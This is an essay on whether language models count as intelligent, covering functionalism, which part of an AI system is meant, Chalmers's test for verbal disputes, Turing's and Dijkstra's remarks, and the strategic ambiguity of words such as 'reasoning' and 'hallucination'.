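Behavioural tests can expose fakes if they are well designed. William Poundstone's *Horse sense about AI* tells the story of Clever Hans, a horse that toured Germany and answered questions by tapping a hoof. When asked for the date of the Friday after Tuesday the eighth, Hans tapped eleven times. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst later showed that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. The horse had been reacting to tiny movements that people made without noticing. Pfungst exposed the trick by asking questions under conditions where it wouldn't work, without having to look inside the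 horse or settle what intelligence is.

The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested a more cautious vocabulary, in which a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as if it had the belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, replies that even the chatbot ELIZA would then have a quasi-desire to learn more about the person it talks to, and that we eventually have to decide between quasi-beliefs and beliefs. The prefix seems even less useful for intelligence, because a proof that a computer can check is still a real proof if the system that found it is called quasi-intelligent.

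### What functionalism has to assume

Functionalists think "intelligent" is a word like "sweet", which describes an effect regardless of what produces it. Artificial sweetener is sweet even though it isn't sugar. Chen and colleagues call intelligence "a functional property that can be realized in different substrates". Meyer makes the same point with aeroplanes. If birds were the only other things that flew, one could "prove" that an Airbus doesn't fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

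These comparisons explain functionalism but don't prove it, since Feser thinks intelligence is like gold, which does depend on what a thing is made of. One way to decide is to imagine discovering that something was made of the wrong material. If a jeweller found that a ring had the wrong atoms, she would say it had never been gold. But if doctors found that a brilliant colleague's brain was made of some unknown material, hardly anyone would say she had never been intelligent. That suggests the functionalist is right about what "intelligent" means, though someone who thinks intelligence needs an immaterial soul might want to know whether the colleague had one before agreeing.

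A functionalist also has to specify which function counts, and in how much detail. Block's table gives the right replies and still doesn't seem intelligent, so matching inputs to outputs can't be enough. If the specification includes too much detail, only human brains will qualify. Most functionalists choose a level in between, such as how a system stores, combines and uses information, but there is no agreed way to decide how much detail to require.

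Functionalism also doesn't imply that language models perform the function. In Mounk's *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, the writer Robert Wright says he thinks they perform the core cognitive functions of the human mind, and admits that not everyone in the field would agree. His claim is factual, and functionalists can reject it. A functionalist who thinks that models can't plan, for instance, has a good reason to deny that they are intelligent.

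The essay in Notes from the Circus complains that AI builders assume a version of functionalism that treats what a mind does as computation, without having argued for it. When people said that language models merely recombine what they have seen, OpenAI's Sam Altman gave a reply that is hopeless as an argument: "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." The complaint is fair, but a view can be right even if its supporters hold it for bad reasons. Functionalism about intelligence is also a more modest view than functionalism about consciousness, since one can doubt that a machine with the right functions would feel pain and still accept that it could be intelligent.

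Meyer says that current systems give every sign of intelligence, so anyone who denies that they are intelligent should devise an experiment in which people succeed and the systems fail. This is a reasonable demand on critics who think that models fall short. But Meyer assumes that performance is the relevant evidence, so his demand will not persuade Searle and Feser, who deny that such an experiment could settle anything.

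*Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) traces this presupposition to Turing. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test of what they say, and so decided what kind of evidence would count. Konigsberg argues that this has constrained AI research for seventy years. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that no evidence would help. When researchers altered Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board and saw its moves change, they learned something about how the network worked that they couldn't have learned from its score. Functionalists should welcome such experiments, since their view concerns a system's internal organisation as well as its answers.

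### Which thing is supposed to be intelligent?

Critics often say that a language model is just a file of numbers, and defenders often point to something an agent recently did. Both may be right, because they are talking about different things. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), which also applies Ryle's idea to AI, observes that a user sees one name, one column of text and one "I". Several models, a database, search tools, safety filters and the software that connects them may be behind these.

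Take the sentence "It noticed that its repair had broken something else, so it tried a cleverer one."

| What "it" refers to | How the sentence sounds | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The file of weights | Odd | The file does nothing by itself |
| The running model | Incomplete | It produces tokens, and other software has to run the repair and return the result |
| The character it presents, such as a helpful assistant | Natural, as with a character in a story | The text describes the character as noticing and trying things |
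| The agent with tools and memory | Ordinary | It changed a program, received the test results and changed the program again |

The encyclopedia's remark about negation helps distinguish the two cases. "The file didn't notice that its repair had broken something else" is as odd as the original sentence, whereas "The agent didn't notice" is a normal complaint that someone could check against the log. So calling the file clever is a category mistake, or something very close to one, while the same claim about the agent is either right or wrong.

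The model file can't do anything until someone loads it onto a machine and connects it to other software, and what it then does depends a good deal on that software. This makes it different from a sleeping chess master, who is still good at chess and will wake up and play. The file is more like sheet music, which isn't loud even if a performance of it is. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) makes the related observation that a model is an abstract object that need not run anywhere.

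Both critics and enthusiasts can easily make this mistake. A critic may reason that a file of numbers can't notice anything, and conclude that the agent can't either. That is like arguing that an orchestra can't be loud because its scores are silent. An enthusiast may see an agent repair a program and credit the model alone, overlooking what the search tools and test software contributed. Lin warns that the same trained model can support very different systems, and finds this confusion even in academic publishers' rules. The Association for Psychological Science tells authors that language models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Whether a system does so in a given case depends on its tools, the prompt and whether anything checks the output against its sources.

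Even within one conversation, some products send one message to a standard model and the next to a reasoning model, as *Where is the Mind?* explains. Chalmers therefore suggests that we talk to a *thread*, a series of running models that take over the conversation from one another. A user who calls the product stupid after one bad answer may be judging only the standard model.

The character a language model produces is a stranger candidate. Anthropic compares the model to an author or actor that can produce many characters, one of which is the assistant. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that, on some views of the mind, a sufficiently rich character has mental states of its own, even if several models produce it in turn. A pirate that a model plays because it was told to "be a pirate" isn't rich enough, because the instruction already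 explains everything the pirate says.

When the assistant in a conversation works out a new proof, the proof is real even if the assistant is a simulated character. A defender of the simulation objection might say that the assistant's intelligence is as fictional as that of Sherlock Holmes. But while Arthur Conan Doyle could write that Holmes had solved a case without solving one himself, he could not have printed a correct proof of a previously unproved theorem as Holmes's work unless somebody had found it. We can still argue about whether the credit for the assistant's proof belongs to the character, the model or the whole system.

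## Is the disagreement only about a word?

Two people may agree about everything a system did to find a proof and still disagree about whether the credit belongs to the model or to the whole system. The larger argument about intelligence could be similar. If both sides agree about what language models do and only use "intelligent" differently, their dispute is verbal and they could drop it.

### Chalmers's test

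The philosopher William James gives a well-known example of a verbal dispute. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were, so once we separate the two meanings there is nothing left to argue about.

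Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what some word means. People often can't say exactly what they mean by a word, so he proposes a test that doesn't need definitions:

1. Forbid the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the two sides still disagree about, and check that this disagreement is part of the original one.
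3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute wasn't wholly verbal. If there isn't, it probably was.

Roughly, the new disagreement is part of the old one if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to agree about the original sentence. A jury that stops using the word "murderer" can still disagree about whether the defendant used the knife, but two astronomers discussing Pluto may have nothing left to disagree about once they stop using the word "planet". The result depends on the people as well as the sentence, since another pair may disagree about "Pluto is a planet" for different reasons.

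### A worked dispute

Suppose Ana says that an LLM agent is intelligent, and Ben says that it is only a calculator for words. We forbid them to use "intelligent" or near-synonyms such as "smart" and "clever". We also forbid "calculator for words", because Ben uses it to mean that the agent isn't intelligent. Any remaining disagreement depends on what else they believe.

**They may disagree about facts.** Ana might expect the agent to learn an unfamiliar game about as quickly as a person would, while Ben expects it to struggle. Or Ana might think the network keeps track of the board and uses this to choose its moves, while Ben thinks it only matches patterns in the list of moves. Experiments can help with both questions.

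However, Ana and Ben may not disagree about intelligence because of the game. Suppose the agent learns the game quickly. If Ben then accepts that it is intelligent, their disagreement about the game was part of the dispute. If he calls it a calculator that can learn games, they did disagree about the game, but they disagreed about intelligence for another reason.

**They may disagree about which capacities matter.** Suppose Ana and Ben make all the same predictions about the agent, but she uses "intelligent" for the ability to reach many kinds of goal and he uses it for the ability to learn from little experience. Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own label, such as intelligence₁ and intelligence₂. Ana and Ben might then agree that the agent has a lot of intelligence₁ and, if its training counts as experience, much less intelligence₂.

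They may still disagree about whether to rely on the agent. Ben may say that a hospital shouldn't rely on a system without much intelligence₂, even if it diagnoses as well as a doctor, because he thinks quick learners deserve more trust. Ana may think that only the diagnoses count. No experiment on the agent will settle this, because they already agree about how it would do. But if Ben's reason is that the agent would fail to diagnose a new disease, and Ana thinks it would succeed, their predictions do differ.

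Ana and Ben might agree about how well the agent would do at every task, when to trust it and how much to admire it, and Ben might still refuse to call it intelligent. They would then disagree only about how to use the word. Cohnitz (2020) says in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over.

The test has an exception. If a language had only one moral word, "good", people forbidden to use it could not state their moral disagreements but would still have them. Chalmers thinks English has few words this basic. "Intelligent" doesn't seem to be one of them, since researchers can easily list capacities such as reasoning and planning instead. Ben could object, without using the word, that the agent has no experience of understanding, but that objection is about consciousness.

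Most real disputes about language models are probably partly verbal. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), people who argue about whether LLMs have minds tend to focus on particular capacities, such as understanding what words mean, so they usually disagree about more than the word "mind". *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal bears a heavy burden of proof, because they are accusing careful people of a pointless argument.

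People can also agree only on the word. Two people may both say that language models are intelligent, when one means that the models know a lot and the other means that the models could run a company.

### Turing's prediction

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". He expected both "the use of words" and "general educated opinion" to have changed by then.

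Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that a 1958 Merriam-Webster dictionary still described machines as unintelligent in one of its definitions of "machine". "This machine thinks" must have sounded like a contradiction to many people. But the meaning of a word can broaden. When Turing wrote about computers in 1936, he meant people who did calculations. By 1950 he was distinguishing between human computers and digital ones.

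Rapaport thinks the use of words has changed as Turing predicted, but educated opinion is divided. Members of the public have friendly conversations with LLMs and often accept their answers as they would a knowledgeable person's, while experts are more likely to probe for weaknesses. He lists 18 things a sceptical expert might require of an intelligent system, including making plans for itself, revising its beliefs and caring about the truth. He thought LLMs lacked many of them, but warned that parts of the list might already be out of date. At least one part now is. He saw no evidence that LLMs could make plans to carry out themselves, but Anthropic's agent has since spent a week on genomics research largely on its own.

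The survey by Højer and colleagues supports his view of educated opinion, at least for early 2025. Anyone who told the surveyed researchers that LLMs are intelligent should have expected to be contradicted.

Turing's prediction could come true in two ways. "Think" could become a broader word, as "computer" did, without anyone changing their mind about machines. Or people could come to believe that machines do what they had always called thinking. Chalmers's test helps to tell these apart. Many people in 1950 would probably have said no if asked, without the word "think", whether a machine would ever explain a joke or find a new mathematical proof. So at least some of the change is in what people believe about machines.

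Rapaport argues that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people consider an LLM intelligent, because that affects how much they trust it. He compares judging intelligence to judging a cooking competition, where a chef can lose because one judge hates blue cheese. The comparison is less convincing because his own list includes making plans, and a judge can be wrong about whether a system does that in a way that no one can be wrong about disliking blue cheese.

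### Dijkstra's submarine

In *The threats to computing science*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1984) called Turing's question "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". He made the remark in passing, in a talk about the unrealistic things people expected from computers. He thought the real challenge was to keep programs simple enough to understand.

The comparison works because we know what submarines do. Two naval engineers who disagree about whether a submarine swims can agree about its propeller, its speed and how deep it can go. Without the word "swim", they would have nothing left to argue about. English speakers happen to say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and this convention makes no difference to how well engineers build submarines.

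Dijkstra's comparison therefore resolves Ana and Ben's dispute only if they agree about everything except the word. Otherwise, they still have to find out whether the agent would cope with a new disease, or decide how much quick learning should count. Asking whether a language model is intelligent often raises a factual question too, because nobody knows yet what the model can do.

Dijkstra thought the choice of words could do harm. In *Computing Science*, he complained that the analogy between programming languages and natural languages had encouraged people to see programming as a problem of communication and delayed a better approach. He also said that, in science, treating inanimate objects as if they were human is a sign of professional immaturity. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, he observed that people plan for tomorrow in "yesterday's vocabulary", although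 the old words don't quite fit.

### Who gains from an ambiguous word?

Some verbal disputes have practical consequences. Chalmers gives the example of a Monty Python sketch in which a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. Whether he got what he paid for depends on what counts as an argument. Accepting a label like "torture" or "terrorism" can change how people respond to an act. Calling a system intelligent may likewise affect whether people trust, buy or fear it.

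LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that AI researchers and companies benefit from words with both an everyday and a technical meaning. Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings, which is normal and usually harmless. They call it strategic when speakers gain from the ambiguity. Their examples include:

| Word | What most people take it to mean | Technical meaning |
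|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Perceiving something that isn't there | A false or invented output |
| Reasoning | Thinking a problem through | Producing intermediate text before the answer |
| Introspection | Looking into one's own mind | Reporting facts about itself that another model can't work out from the same training data |
| Alignment | Harmony with human values | Training towards a narrower stand-in, such as people's ratings |
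| Agent | Someone who deliberates and may be responsible for the result | A program that calls a model and other tools repeatedly until it meets a stopping condition |

Suppose a company announces that its model can reason. Investors and journalists take the word in its everyday sense and are impressed. If a critic objects, the company can reply that it meant only that the model writes out intermediate steps. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting". It can happen without anyone intending to mislead, because an impressive word helps researchers get attention, companies sell products and journalists write headlines. LaCroix and colleagues still hold the speakers responsible, because the misunderstanding is easy to foresee.

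Caveats don't always help. Jason Wei and colleagues, who popularised chain-of-thought prompting, wrote that they were leaving open whether the network was actually reasoning. But they called their paper "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", and many more people will have seen the title than the caveat. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about a similar habit in the 1970s, advising any programmer tempted to call part of a program UNDERSTAND to call it G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

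This is a good explanation of why such words spread, but it doesn't show that they are inaccurate. If a model does think problems through, a journalist who takes "reasoning" in its everyday sense hasn't made a mistake. LaCroix and colleagues need a separate argument for their belief that artificial intelligence, in the sense that companies advertise, doesn't exist.

Critics of AI can also benefit from an ambiguity. The claim that a system "only does statistics" has a narrow meaning that is hard to deny, but it also suggests that the system can't do anything difficult. A critic can rely on that suggestion, then retreat to the narrow meaning when a model proves a theorem.

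Some evidence links trust in a system to the belief that it is intelligent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people who attributed more knowledge, memory and reasoning to ChatGPT were more likely to take its advice. People who attributed more emotion to it were slightly less likely to. The study doesn't show that the attributions caused the trust, and it didn't test the effect of the word "intelligent". More trust isn't always bad. In other experiments the paper describes, accurate advice from an AI assistant improved people's answers to reasoning problems, while faulty advice made them do worse than people without an assistant.

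### The danger of refusing the word

The consultant Tim Dasey, in *AI Doesn't Fit in a Box, and Neither Should Brains*, worries instead that people who insist AI isn't "really" intelligent tend to discount what it can do, and so fail to prepare for its effects on jobs and education. He compares the denial to a comfort blanket. An employer who wants to know whether a system can do a job won't care whether it counts as intelligent.

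Rapaport calls this kind of error "anthropectomy", a word borrowed from two philosophers who write about animals. It means wrongly denying that something has a human trait, whereas anthropomorphism means wrongly attributing one. Warning people against only one of these errors may push them towards the other.

Dasey offers no measurements, so we don't know how many people underrate AI because they refuse to call it intelligent. Some may refuse because they already underrate it. He also thinks the yes-or-no question is malformed, like asking whether a bean bag is "really" a chair. This seems too strong, because a word with unclear cases can also have clear ones. A dining chair is clearly a chair, and a lamp clearly isn't. We have to look at a language model to find out whether it is a clear case or an unclear one.

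### Keep the word, qualify it or replace it?

| Policy | Example | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | "This agent is intelligent" | It is short, and it warns people to expect competence at tasks nobody has listed | People may expect everything that goes with intelligence in a person |
| Qualify it | "This agent has intelligence₁" | It marks a difference from people | Someone has to explain the qualifier, and others may drop it |
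| Replace it | "This agent repaired 40 of the 50 faults we gave it" | Anyone can check it | It is long, goes out of date and says little about other tasks |

**Keeping the word** best meets Carnap's test of similarity to ordinary use, but it can mislead. A person who can write a good legal argument can usually also tell when a question is beyond them, and a user may wrongly assume the same of a language model. Freire and colleagues accept mental terms as shorthand if the speaker makes clear what the terms cover. That is reasonable among specialists, but Wei's title shows how easily the explanation gets lost.

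**Qualifying the word** is a compromise that may satisfy neither side. Some researchers credit LLMs with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections useful for prediction, without claiming that the models grasp concepts as humans do. Freire and colleagues report that other cognitive scientists found even this "misguided and downright dangerous". People also stop noticing qualifiers, and few who say "artificial intelligence" today mean "artificial" as a warning.

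Freire and colleagues recommend **replacing the word** with named capacities. This works well if the capacities are specific, but "reasoning" and "planning" can be as ambiguous as "intelligence", so we may have to avoid those words too. New words also have their own connotations. Researchers who dislike "hallucination" have proposed "confabulation", "bullshit" and "AI mirage", which are also metaphors. LaCroix and colleagues give "statistical association or memorised text" as the literal description of a model's knowledge, but this assumes that the model has learned nothing more general.

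A hospital choosing a diagnostic system should ask about specific capacities, because it needs to know how often the system misses a tumour. But a school deciding whether to keep setting essays as homework may be better prepared by being told that language models are intelligent than by a list of what last year's models could do, even if some of its teachers then expect too much of them.
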